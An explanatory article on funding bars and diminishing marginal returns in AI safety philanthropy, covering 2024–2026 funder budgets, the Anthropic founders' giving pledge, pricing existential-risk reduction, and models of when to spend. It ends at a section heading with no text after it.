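# The funding bar and diminishing marginal returns as AI safety budgets grow

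## What a funding bar is and how much money AI safety now has

A funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will make a grant. Cost-effectiveness is the good a funder expects from a grant, divided by what the grant costs. A funder with $10 million to give and $25 million of plausible applications has to refuse some good ones, and it uses the bar to decide which. The bar matters more than it used to in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems through technical research, policy work and training people to do both. Philanthropic giving to the field roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and much more may follow.

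Suppose the $25 million consists of five applications for $5 million each, and the funder can measure the good each would do in units. The best would produce 50 units and the others 30, 20, 10 and 5. With $10 million, the funder takes the first two. They yield 10 and 6 units per million dollars, so the bar is 6, and the application that would have yielded 4 gets nothing, although there is nothing wrong with it. If the budget doubles to $20 million, the funder takes four of the five and the bar drops to 2. Total good rises from 80 units to 110, which is 38% more good for twice the money. Each extra dollar does less good as total spending rises, which economists call diminishing returns.

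In the same example, average value differs from marginal value. The funder's first $10 million averages 8 units per million, but the next $5 million would go to the application worth 4 per million, so a donor thinking of adding money should ignore the average. The marginal grant is the least valuable one a funder still makes, or the next one it would make with more money. A funder with an excellent average record may have only mediocre marginal grants left.

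Real funders have to estimate these scores. When safety work succeeds, the result is often a disaster that doesn't happen, so the good done is hard to measure and funders get little feedback on their estimates. If the estimates are poor enough, a funder can't tell the application worth 6 from the one worth 4, and the exact position of the bar matters less than it seems to.

Funders call the extra money an organisation can use at or above a given cost-effectiveness its room for more funding. The same organisation might have $10 million of room at a bar of 2 and none at a bar of 6. The equivalent for a whole field is its absorptive capacity, which is how much money the field can use in a given period before the value of extra spending falls below the bar.

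The bar comes up when people ask why a well-regarded organisation is still short of money. Muehlhauser (2026), who leads a team at Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, was recruiting staff for it in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* when a commenter objected that five well-known groups could absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons why such groups still have funding gaps. Some could do worthwhile things with more money, but "not above our ROI bar on the current margin" (ROI is return on investment). Some want to depend less on Coefficient. Others have found new uses for money since their last grant, or are waiting in a queue because Coefficient has too few people to assess them. So an organisation with a funding gap may have fallen below the bar or may still be waiting to be assessed, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

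### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, recommends grants in about a dozen causes. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what, ranks Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest AI safety funder.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time recommenders. Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026. In 2025, 86% of the fund's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs some funds itself. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and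 new projects from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, aims to build the field's capacity to absorb funding before a lot of new money arrives, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of the AI company OpenAI, is the only large new funder.

These funders don't share a single bar. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimated that it can typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. One reason is that Good Ventures passes over some good opportunities, and Coefficient gave the example of certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Another is that many grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source, so a dollar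 from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give roughly a dollar more. Coefficient was appealing for donors when it made this estimate and showed no calculation behind it, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Its reasons seem sound, though, and they imply that a proposal below one funder's bar can be well above another's.

### What they spend

Coefficient Giving has published the clearest year-by-year funding figures. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). By September 2026, it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

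| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M | $351M | over $1B | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate for "AI resilience" |
| Longview | about $30M or less | over $60M | $200M | Money it directs; the 2026 figure is a target from old hiring materials |
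| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41M | $35M | $64M | All its grants, most of them for AI |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | about $15M | $25–40M | Outside estimates |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $5–6M | $1.2M | $4M | Grants on record, then expected grants |

There are two versions of Coefficient's $1 billion figure. In May 2026, Muehlhauser expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures during the year, plus more from the other donors Coefficient advises. That $1 billion covers one donor's money across all AI grantmaking, whereas the September figure covers a list of subjects, apparently regardless of donor. The two must overlap heavily, so adding them would count much of the same money twice.

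Both also differ from what grantees will spend in 2026, because some of the money that Coefficient commits that year will pay salaries in 2028. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Totals for the whole field are rougher. For 2024, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy received around 20 times as much as AI safety. Climate philanthropy came to about $9–15 billion in 2023, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety, but the 2024 column of the table adds up to only about $245 million. Smaller donors and a rounded multiple may explain part of the gap, as may policy grants if Coefficient's $168 million excludes them. The 2024 total is too uncertain to support a precise growth rate.

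The entries in Manifund's digest sum to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2025 total includes $409 million for Coefficient, which is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because Manifund counts every public grant from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which is a general fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, which also includes funders missing from the table above, such as Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, at up to $100 million each.

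Parts of the 2026 total are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, a category that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Still, halving the OpenAI Foundation and Longview entries would leave more than $1.6 billion. These totals exclude government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

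### The money that may follow

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that promise at $112 billion, based on the offer price of $83 a share.

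In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation at the time. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put it at $79.4 billion, based on the latest private share price. The pledge grew without any founder promising more, and a fall in the market could shrink it again. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and stood at $88.30 by the end of that week, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

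Sataua reports that Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders could give directly to charities, or put the money into private foundations or donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for charity until the donor picks a recipient).

Separately, Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would hold about $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. AI safety groups may not receive much of this. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Anthropic will keep much of its public-benefit work, including its safety research, inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. The only use Anthropic has singled out is addressing AI's effect on jobs.

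Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are another source of money. The company matches their gifts of equity and says roughly half of them take part in donation matching. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard, so little of this wealth can have reached grantees' 2026 budgets.

Two widely used forecasts of the resulting flow cover giving to all causes. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, later gave a figure of about $40 billion a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes his figure as a projection conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The near agreement between the two forecasts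 is weak confirmation, since both depend on what the same few companies turn out to be worth. For scale, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

How much of this will go to AI safety is unknown. Transformer named political campaigns and global health charities as other likely recipients, and Pollard found anti-poverty and animal welfare groups preparing for a share. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that includes investments as well as grants. Coefficient Giving, which is better placed than most to know, is planning for "a potential wave" of new funding but says its size and timing are unclear. As one small clue, the OpenAI Foundation planned to give at least $1 billion across all its programmes within about a year, and Manifund's guess for AI resilience is a quarter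 of that.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates the share with a scenario model, which its author does not present as a forecast. The model starts with the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth, and makes assumptions about how much they can sell, how fast they pay it out and which causes they choose. In the base case, annual funding available to AI safety rises nearly 17-fold, from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, and then stays level until 2035. The field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it in 2028 and could not use the full amount until 2033.

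That model's starting point is too low. It puts the field's 2025 funding at $0.22 billion, but Coefficient alone committed $351 million that year, and the model's figure for 2027 is less than half of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Compared with the 2026 total of about $1.85 billion, $6.84 billion would be 3.7 times as much. The estimate of what the field can use looks low for the same reason, although funders commit money before the field uses it. The $6.84 billion figure also depends on an assumed split between causes that no donor has announced.

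If 1% of $37 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would gain $370 million a year, a fifth of its 2026 total. If 10% did, its annual funding would triple, and an application that fell below the bar in 2026 might clear it easily two years later.

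## Defining the bar by the value of the last dollar

When a funder with a fixed budget pays for grants in order of the good they do per dollar, starting with the highest, as in the earlier example, it can't do better by moving money around, because any dollar it moved would go to a grant that does less good per dollar. The bar is the value of the last dollar it spends.

In a second example, again with invented numbers, a funder has $5 million and five applicants. One applicant, a training programme, wants $2 million, and its grant can be split. The first million would train the strongest students and yield 10 units of good, and the second would train weaker students and yield 3. The funder therefore ranks the two parts, or tranches, separately.

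| Grant | Cost | Units of good | Units per $1M | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security laboratory | $1M | 12 | 12 | $1M |
| Training programme, first tranche | $1M | 10 | 10 | $2M |
| Policy institute | $2M | 16 | 8 | $4M |
| Workshop series | $1M | 5 | 5 | $5M |
| Training programme, second tranche | $1M | 3 | 3 | $6M |
| Newsletter | $1M | 2 | 2 | $7M |

The money runs out after the workshops, so the bar is 5 units per million and the grants do 43 units of good in total. If the funder had treated the training programme as a single grant, it would have seen 13 units for $2 million, or 6.5 per million, and ranked it above the workshops. It would then have paid for both tranches, turned the workshops down and ended up with 41 units. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, sometimes split grants into tranches when it re-ranked its past grants, as it explained in early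 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

Paying for the second tranche would be a mistake because it would produce 3 units of good for a million dollars, while the workshops would produce 5 for the same amount. The net loss would be 2 units. In general, a grant's net value is the good it does minus the product of its cost and the bar. For the policy institute, that is 16 − (2 × 5), or 6 units.

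Following the ranking can give a slightly worse result when grants can't be divided. With only $3 million, a funder working down the list would pay for the laboratory and the first tranche, then fund the workshops because it couldn't afford the policy institute, for a total of 27 units. The laboratory and the institute together would have produced 28. The loss is never more than the value of the grant that didn't fit, so a funder that makes hundreds of grants can mostly ignore it.

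By the same logic, if the last dollar does more good in one programme than in another, the funder should move money to the better one until the two are equal. Coefficient Giving expects its own bar to equal the value of GiveWell's marginal grant around 2026. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that directs money to global health programmes.

### When the last dollar is years away

A funder with an endowment can also save. In January 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained its reasoning about this in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If returns diminish, the last dollar a funder ever gives should be its least valuable one. Giving a dollar today means giving up whatever that last dollar would have bought. So each year the funder should pay for everything it finds that is more valuable than what the last dollar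 would buy, and save the rest.

Savings also grow, which raises today's bar. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes $1.63 million in ten years. Suppose the funder in the example expects to make its last grant in ten years and to get 4 units per million from it. A million saved today would then buy about 6.5 units, so today's bar is about 6.5 units per million. The workshops, at 5, now fall below the bar, although the funder can afford them.

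The bar therefore depends on a forecast of future grants as well as a ranking of present ones. If the funder expects its last grant to yield only 2 units per million, today's bar drops to about 3.3 and the workshops pass, although nothing about them has changed.

For AI safety, the forecast depends heavily on when the most important years will come. Cotra expected good opportunities to be most plentiful roughly five or ten years before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Earlier, people know less about what will help, and fewer want to do the work. Later, so much other money may have arrived that each dollar does less. In the same interview, she put her median date for transformative AI at 2055. A funder who expects it within a few years has less reason to hold money back, because there is much less time for savings to grow or for better grants to turn up.

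The forecast also depends on what other donors will do. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026) reports an expectation that new AI wealth will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. If that is right, the marginal safety grant may be worse in 2028 than in 2026, and existing funders should lower their bars before the new money comes. A few years earlier, funding had shrunk instead. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by half before recovering half of the loss, and the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of AI safety, collapsed, so Open Philanthropy raised its bar.

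### Choosing a unit

Funders need a unit for measuring the value of the last dollar, and global health has a fairly good one. GiveWell measures programmes in multiples of a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. The benchmark includes only the value of the extra goods and services they can buy. Doubling one such person's consumption is worth one unit, and a dollar of cash produces about 0.003 units. As of May 2026, GiveWell's bar is 6 times the benchmark, so a programme has to produce about 0.018 units per dollar to meet it.

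GiveWell sets its bar where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it, so it lowers the bar when it expects more money. In 2025, the bar was 8 times the benchmark, while GiveWell's grants averaged about 16 times. It expects the cut from 8 to 6 to add around $90 million of grants this year, and in *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) it set a target of at least $500 million in total. If the other $410 million does as well as the 2025 average, the value of the average grant will fall by about a tenth, to about 14 times the benchmark, while the value of the marginal grant falls by a quarter.

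Cotra pointed out that cash transfers could absorb more money than Open Philanthropy had, at roughly constant returns, because so many people are extremely poor. Global health funders can therefore fall back on cash transfers, so their last dollar should never do less good than a cash transfer would.

GiveWell used to base this benchmark on the cash programme of one charity, GiveDirectly. New research then led GiveWell to conclude that the programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought (GiveDirectly, 2024). If GiveWell had kept that programme as its benchmark, a malaria programme rated at 10 times cash would have dropped to about 3 times, even though it saved just as many lives. GiveWell redefined the benchmark to keep its value about the same.

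Funders who try to prevent catastrophes have nothing so convenient. Some have tried pricing reductions in existential risk, which is the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual unit is the basis point, or 0.01 percentage points, such as a cut in risk from 3% to 2.99%. This scale gives dollars per unit of good, so a funder's bar is the most it will pay per basis point.

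### Cotra's estimate

Open Philanthropy wanted a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", Cotra's term for something longtermist that could absorb a great deal of money at roughly constant returns. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most. The AI safety field was too small for that much money in 2021, so Open Philanthropy looked at faster responses to new diseases. The money would pay for vaccines against whole families of viruses, stockpiles, and tools for identifying a new pathogen on the spot.

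The calculation assumes that humanity will eventually learn to detect and stop new diseases quickly, and that more spending would bring that day forward. If that happened in 2040 instead of 2041, the world would avoid some fraction of one year's existential risk from pandemics. Dividing the cost by the reduction in risk gave about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Cotra considered this quite good, since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output.

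The answer depends on quantities that nobody can observe. Suppose the programme costs $10 billion, brings the technology forward by one year, and removes half of that year's risk. It then costs $200 trillion per world saved if the annual risk of an existential pandemic is 1 in 10,000, and ten times as much if the risk is 1 in 100,000. Either figure doubles if the programme brings the technology forward by six months instead of a year.

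Cotra intended the figure to be conservative. She thought work on AI was more cost-effective at the time, and she mainly wanted to find out whether a longtermist funder could spend a very large sum reasonably well. So $20 billion is best read as a ceiling on what such a funder should pay, if the inputs are about right. She then began a second estimate, for AI, which imagined ten projects that would each take a tenth of the money. In *AMA* (2021), an online question session, Cotra described this as working out how much risk reduction the "last long-termist dollar" would buy.

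### Zhang's question and its answers

Later that year, Linch Zhang, a researcher interested in how to prioritise between risks, asked the effective altruism (EA) community how much it would pay to cut existential risk over the next hundred years by one basis point, in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01% chance...* (2021).

Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point of reduction if the estimate was robust, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the grant was urgent. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding a project straight away but favoured research and seed money, partly because richer donors might arrive later. He opposed funding work that cost much more than $10 billion per basis point. Others reached very different figures.

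| Method | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Assume Long-Term Future Fund grants are 10–100 times as good as global health grants | $34M–$340M |
| Zhang's figure for robust estimates | $100M |
| One respondent's gut estimate | $1B |
| Value 7 billion living people at $5,000 each | $3.5B |
| Cotra's pathogen programme | $20B |
| Value all future years, with a discount rate of 3–5% | $70B–$333B |
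| The same, with a discount rate of 0.01% | $100T |

The highest price is about three million times the lowest. Much of the gap exists because people were answering two different questions. The $3.5 billion figure and the prices in the last two rows estimate what a reduction in risk is worth. A funding bar depends on what else the funder could buy with limited money, and that can make the bar far lower. A funder with $50 billion can't pay $100 trillion, and shouldn't pay $3.5 billion for a reduction it could buy elsewhere for $100 million. One commenter acknowledged that the discounted figures were upper bounds for this reason.

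The lower prices are closer to what a funder needs, but they rest on little evidence. Zhang worked partly backwards from a single unnamed project that people had recently come to think was worth funding. The respondent who estimated $34–340 million started from someone else's guess about the relative value of grants and warned that this was the wrong way to answer the question.

A friend of Zhang's tried something closer to a last-dollar calculation, dividing all the available money by all the remaining risk and then adjusting for the difference between average and marginal grants. The same discussion included a commenter's guess that effective altruism might have $50 billion and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that existential risk this century is one in six, or about 1,670 basis points. Dividing the first by the second gives an average price of about $30 million per basis point, assuming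 the money could remove all of the risk. If it could remove only a tenth, the average price would be $300 million, and the last basis point would cost more than that. The result depends mostly on how much risk money can remove, so a funder needs to know that before using the method.

Zhang's definition of risk counts any catastrophe that permanently destroys more than half of humanity's potential. A disaster that left 51% of that potential wouldn't count at all, while one that left 49% would count as much as extinction. Two grants could therefore score the same even though one protects almost twice as much value as the other.

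With 8 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Cotra's $20 billion per basis point comes to $25,000 per life, about five times what GiveWell's best charities need to save one. Zhang's $100 million comes to $125 per life, which makes preventing extinction a better buy than global health even for someone who cares only about people alive today. At Cotra's price, it is a better buy only if future generations count too.

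### Comparing worldviews

Whether to count future generations is a moral question, and better cost estimates won't settle it. Cotra said that longtermists think the future is perhaps 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. If a funder measured everything in one unit, even a small credence in longtermism would lead it to spend all of its money on preventing catastrophes, and no global health grant would ever clear the bar. *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism* tried to derive a bar from the number of beings that extinction would destroy, starting with six estimates that differed enormously.

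Open Philanthropy avoided the need for a common unit by dividing its money between worldviews and finding the value of the last dollar separately within each. It then only has to use the bar to compare grants that serve the same values. But it can no longer test the split by checking whether the last dollars are equally valuable, so it has to choose the split on other grounds. Cotra suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money through "fairness agreements", the deals that people with different worldviews would have made before they knew how the world would turn out.

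A funder can sometimes set a minimum without solving this problem. *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* argues that longtermists should expect to find options at least as good as saving a life for $5,000, because they can always give to the best global health charities. That seems right if they think the long-run effects of saving lives are good.

A funder that supports only AI safety avoids the comparison with malaria nets, but it still has to compare different kinds of catastrophe. Cotra said in 2021 that Open Philanthropy cared about preventing extinction, preventing other permanent catastrophes, and turning acceptable futures into very good ones. She was unsure how much weight each deserved, and said that Open Philanthropy's grantmaking didn't draw fine distinctions between them. A funder choosing between preventing extinction and preventing a permanent dictatorship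 has to weigh one against the other, at least implicitly.

### False confidence

People may also trust a precise bar too much. In September 2022, Zhang added a note to his question calling his figures off-the-cuff. In it he warned that people might base large decisions on them, each treating the last person's use of a number as evidence for it. By then he thought that reducing risk probably cost more than he had estimated. GiveWell has much better data and still calls its own estimates "extremely rough". When two programmes score about the same, it relies heavily on other evidence, such as an organisation's track record.

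More research may not settle how much a grant to reduce catastrophic risks is worth. In Cotra's experience, most large, lasting disagreements about questions such as the size of the risk from AI come from how people intuitively weigh the evidence. Two careful researchers could therefore study the same grant for a year and still disagree about its value by a factor of ten.

A funder that makes one grant and refuses another has a bar even if it doesn't state one, and a stated bar is easier for other people to criticise. Rough figures can also settle some cases. Zhang's example was asteroids, for which Ord put the existential risk this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. Removing all of that risk is worth at most $1 million at Zhang's price and $200 million at Cotra's, so a $1 billion programme fails at both. The uncertainty does matter for a $50 million programme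 that removed the whole risk, because it would pass only at Cotra's price.

A funder with a fixed budget also needs less information than these prices suggest. If it overestimates the value of every grant in the $5 million example tenfold, the ranking stays the same and the same applicants get the money. Errors that differ from grant to grant can still change the ranking. If the funder overrates present grants but not future ones, it will spend too fast, even if it ranks the present grants correctly.

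According to Open Philanthropy's 2023 account, the ideal way to set the bar would be to estimate the value per dollar of every grant, including unknown future ones, and make any grant that beat the worst one it would otherwise ever make. Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder, had tried this and seen others try, but never got recommendations he trusted enough to override his informal judgement. He thought doing it well would take far more work, and that the time was better used to find and assess grants. Open Philanthropy instead ranked its grants by rough estimates and intuition, and set the bar at a level that would keep its spending reasonable for its capital.

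## Deciding how much to spend each year

A funder can also set its bar by choosing a yearly budget that its capital can sustain, then funding the highest-ranked grants until it has spent that budget. To choose the budget, it has to decide how long its capital should last, which seems easier than valuing grants that nobody has proposed yet.

### How long the money lasts

Suppose a funder earns a return of r after inflation and spends the same real amount at the end of each year. To use up its capital in exactly n years, it should spend this share of its initial capital every year:

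r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table applies the formula to a funder that has $30 million, earns a 5% return, and can choose from the previous section's list of grants every year.

| Spend-down period | Share of initial capital spent each year | Yearly budget | Bar (units per $1M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5.5% | $1.6M | 12 |
| 20 years | 8.0% | $2.4M | 10 |
| 5 years | 23.1% | $6.9M | 3 |

A funder with $10 billion that earns $500 million in the first year can spend about $800 million a year over 20 years, or about $550 million a year over 50. The 20-year budget isn't much bigger because investment returns cover most of the first year's grants in both plans. A five-year plan spends $2.3 billion a year.

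The choice between a five-year and a 20-year plan therefore matters a great deal to anyone who expects transformative AI soon. Five years into a 20-year plan, a funder still has 83% of its initial capital, which is a poor result if the important years are over. Switching to the five-year plan multiplies the yearly budget by 2.9. If we assume, for a rough estimate, that the marginal grant is worth half as much whenever spending doubles, the funding bar falls to about 35% of its old level.

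When Open Philanthropy set its bar in early 2023, it chose to spend at about half the rate that would use up its capital within about 20 years. That is around 4% of the capital a year, so at a 5% return the capital would have kept growing. Open Philanthropy expected good opportunities to grow faster than its capital for a few years, and it hoped other funders would have arrived by the time its money ran out. So a funder using the budget method still forecasts future grants when it chooses the spend-down period.

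Its successor, Coefficient Giving, now spends much more and is on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Keeping that up for 20 years would take about $25 billion of capital, and five years would take about $8.7 billion.

### Models of when to spend

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a fixed end date is only a rough guide. The economist Philip Trammell has studied how a "patient philanthropist", one who cares about the future nearly as much as the present, should spread spending over time. In the simplest version, a single funder earns a constant return r and discounts the future at a rate δ, which includes the chance each year that money stops being useful. Marginal value is proportional to spending to the power −η. The funder has the best plan when moving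 a dollar from one year to another wouldn't help, and the standard solution is to spend this share of its remaining capital each year:

r − (r − δ) ÷ η

Under the halving rule, η is 1 and the share is δ. A funder that sees a 2% chance each year that its money will stop being useful should spend 2% of what it has left each year, and one that sees a 20% chance should spend 20%. The investment return doesn't affect the share because faster growth gives the funder more dollars later but makes each of them worth less.

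Trammell also treats the problem as a game between funders. A patient donor can save its money for later while less patient donors fund today's work. In AI safety the order may be reversed, with existing funders spending first because most of the new donors' money has yet to arrive.

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model of spending to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety and spends it on research or on influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The model finds the spending schedule that gives the best chance of a good outcome, given the user's probabilities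 for when AGI will arrive.

Users of Cook and Corlouer's model can set about 40 inputs. The pair's guesses included $4 billion of starting capital, a return that falls from 20% to 8.5%, and a 2% discount rate for other catastrophes. They assumed steeply diminishing returns, so that doubling research spending in a year produces only 23% more research progress. Their recommended spending rates for the rest of the 2020s depended mainly on timelines and on how hard they assumed AI safety to be.

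| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

They estimated that the field was spending at most 3% of its capital a year at the time, which was too little in every case. If safety is hard and AGI is distant, the funder does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is close, it has no time to save. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the outcome by 38% when the median AGI date was 2030 and safety was easy, but by under 2% when the median was 2050 and safety was hard. So a funder with long timelines loses little by getting the rate somewhat wrong.

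The exact percentages deserve little trust. Trammell reviewed the model and found mistakes he thought large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable. One mistake made the value of money spent after a last-minute warning of AGI depend on whether the user counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending.

The model's starting capital came from an estimate of $32 billion for the whole effective altruism community, including the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX. He lost that fortune the next month, so the figure was soon out of date. Because the model recommends saving more when there is less money, the loss should have lowered the recommended spending rates.

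Estimating the field's capital in 2026 presents a similar problem. Its annual giving of $1.85 billion is 18.5% of its capital if that capital is $10 billion, but less than 4% if pledges count and the total is $50 billion.

### The 2026 argument over waiting

In the July 2026 Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson argued that philanthropists should save most of their money to spend during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. They thought investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then. AI workers could also replace human ones, so hiring would no longer limit how fast organisations could grow.

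In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) argued that large donors should give away 30–50% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, whereas a draft by MacAskill had suggested about 5%. Spread evenly, these figures come to roughly 9–15% and 1.5% a year. Carol N's range is similar to the 2022 model's results for AGI arriving around 2040, while MacAskill's figure is lower than any of the model's recommended rates.

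The reply depends mainly on what other donors will do. Carol N assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to its share of that year's philanthropic funding. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of the total. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, it can give $10 billion. But other donors hold AI shares too, so the $100 billion a year that Carol N expects from them would also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's gift would be only 1% of the total.

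This comparison exaggerates the effect. Total funding of $2 billion is about right for AI safety in 2026, but $100 billion is more than twice the $40 billion that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add for all causes. If AI safety got a tenth of that, other donors would be giving $40 billion a year after tenfold growth, and the saved $10 billion would be a fifth of the total. That is much less than half, so waiting is still worse.

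How much waiting loses depends on how fast returns diminish. In this milder case, total spending rises 25-fold. Under the halving rule, each later dollar does a twenty-fifth as much good as a dollar today, so a saved dollar that has grown to ten does 40% as much good as it would if spent now. If η is 0.5, each later dollar does a fifth as much good, so the saved money does twice as much good as it would now. Waiting and spending now break even when η is about 0.7. People who disagree about waiting may therefore disagree mostly about η, although they rarely put it that way.

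Cheap AI labour also doesn't determine whether funders should spend now or wait. If every funder's dollar buys ten times as much research, the field gets far more research and each additional piece matters less. Under the halving rule, these two effects cancel exactly. Waiting looks better if AI labour lets the field use much more money before returns fall, as MacAskill and Davidson expect.

All of this assumes that money will still be useful during an intelligence explosion. A commenter under Carol N's reply quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that by then humanity will either have lost or have plenty of funding. Cook has guessed that capital probably won't be useful after superintelligence, and so favours giving more aggressively. MacAskill is less worried about extinction than Mowshowitz, according to Carol N, and thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously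 in value, so there could still be a lot to influence at that stage. But he worries that philanthropy can only grow by learning from real projects, one after another, and that no amount of AI labour could speed this up.

That worry supports spending some money early. Organisations need years to find out what works and earn people's trust, and funders need practice too. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post from May 2026, argued that money given in 2026 could buy things that money given in 2028 could not, because political opportunities were passing and talented young people were choosing careers. The argument about careers seems stronger than the one about politics, since the 2026 midterms are over but there will be another election in 2028.

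Another reason to wait is that funders will know more later. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that money stops being useful, and savings earn 5%. A dollar held for a year is then worth 84 cents in expectation, so new information would have to make grants about 19% better to justify the delay. If the annual chance is 2%, the dollar is worth about $1.03, so waiting a year is slightly better even if the funder learns nothing, provided the available grants are as good as they were a year earlier.

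There may also be too few good grants now. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to fund. Coefficient has since increased its spending several times over, so the supply of good grants was not fixed. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that new money might take years to spend because so few people can assess grants. Some funders will therefore end up saving money even if they would prefer to spend it.

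The case for spending faster seems stronger for a funder who expects transformative AI within about five years, mainly because so much other money is likely to arrive later. This supports a lower bar now, but not grants that do almost no good. Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, regardless of when they expect transformative AI. *Donating 80 while it still counts* describes why its author is already drawing down savings to donate, having concluded that the savings would matter in only one of three possible AI futures.

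### When donors' wealth depends on AI shares

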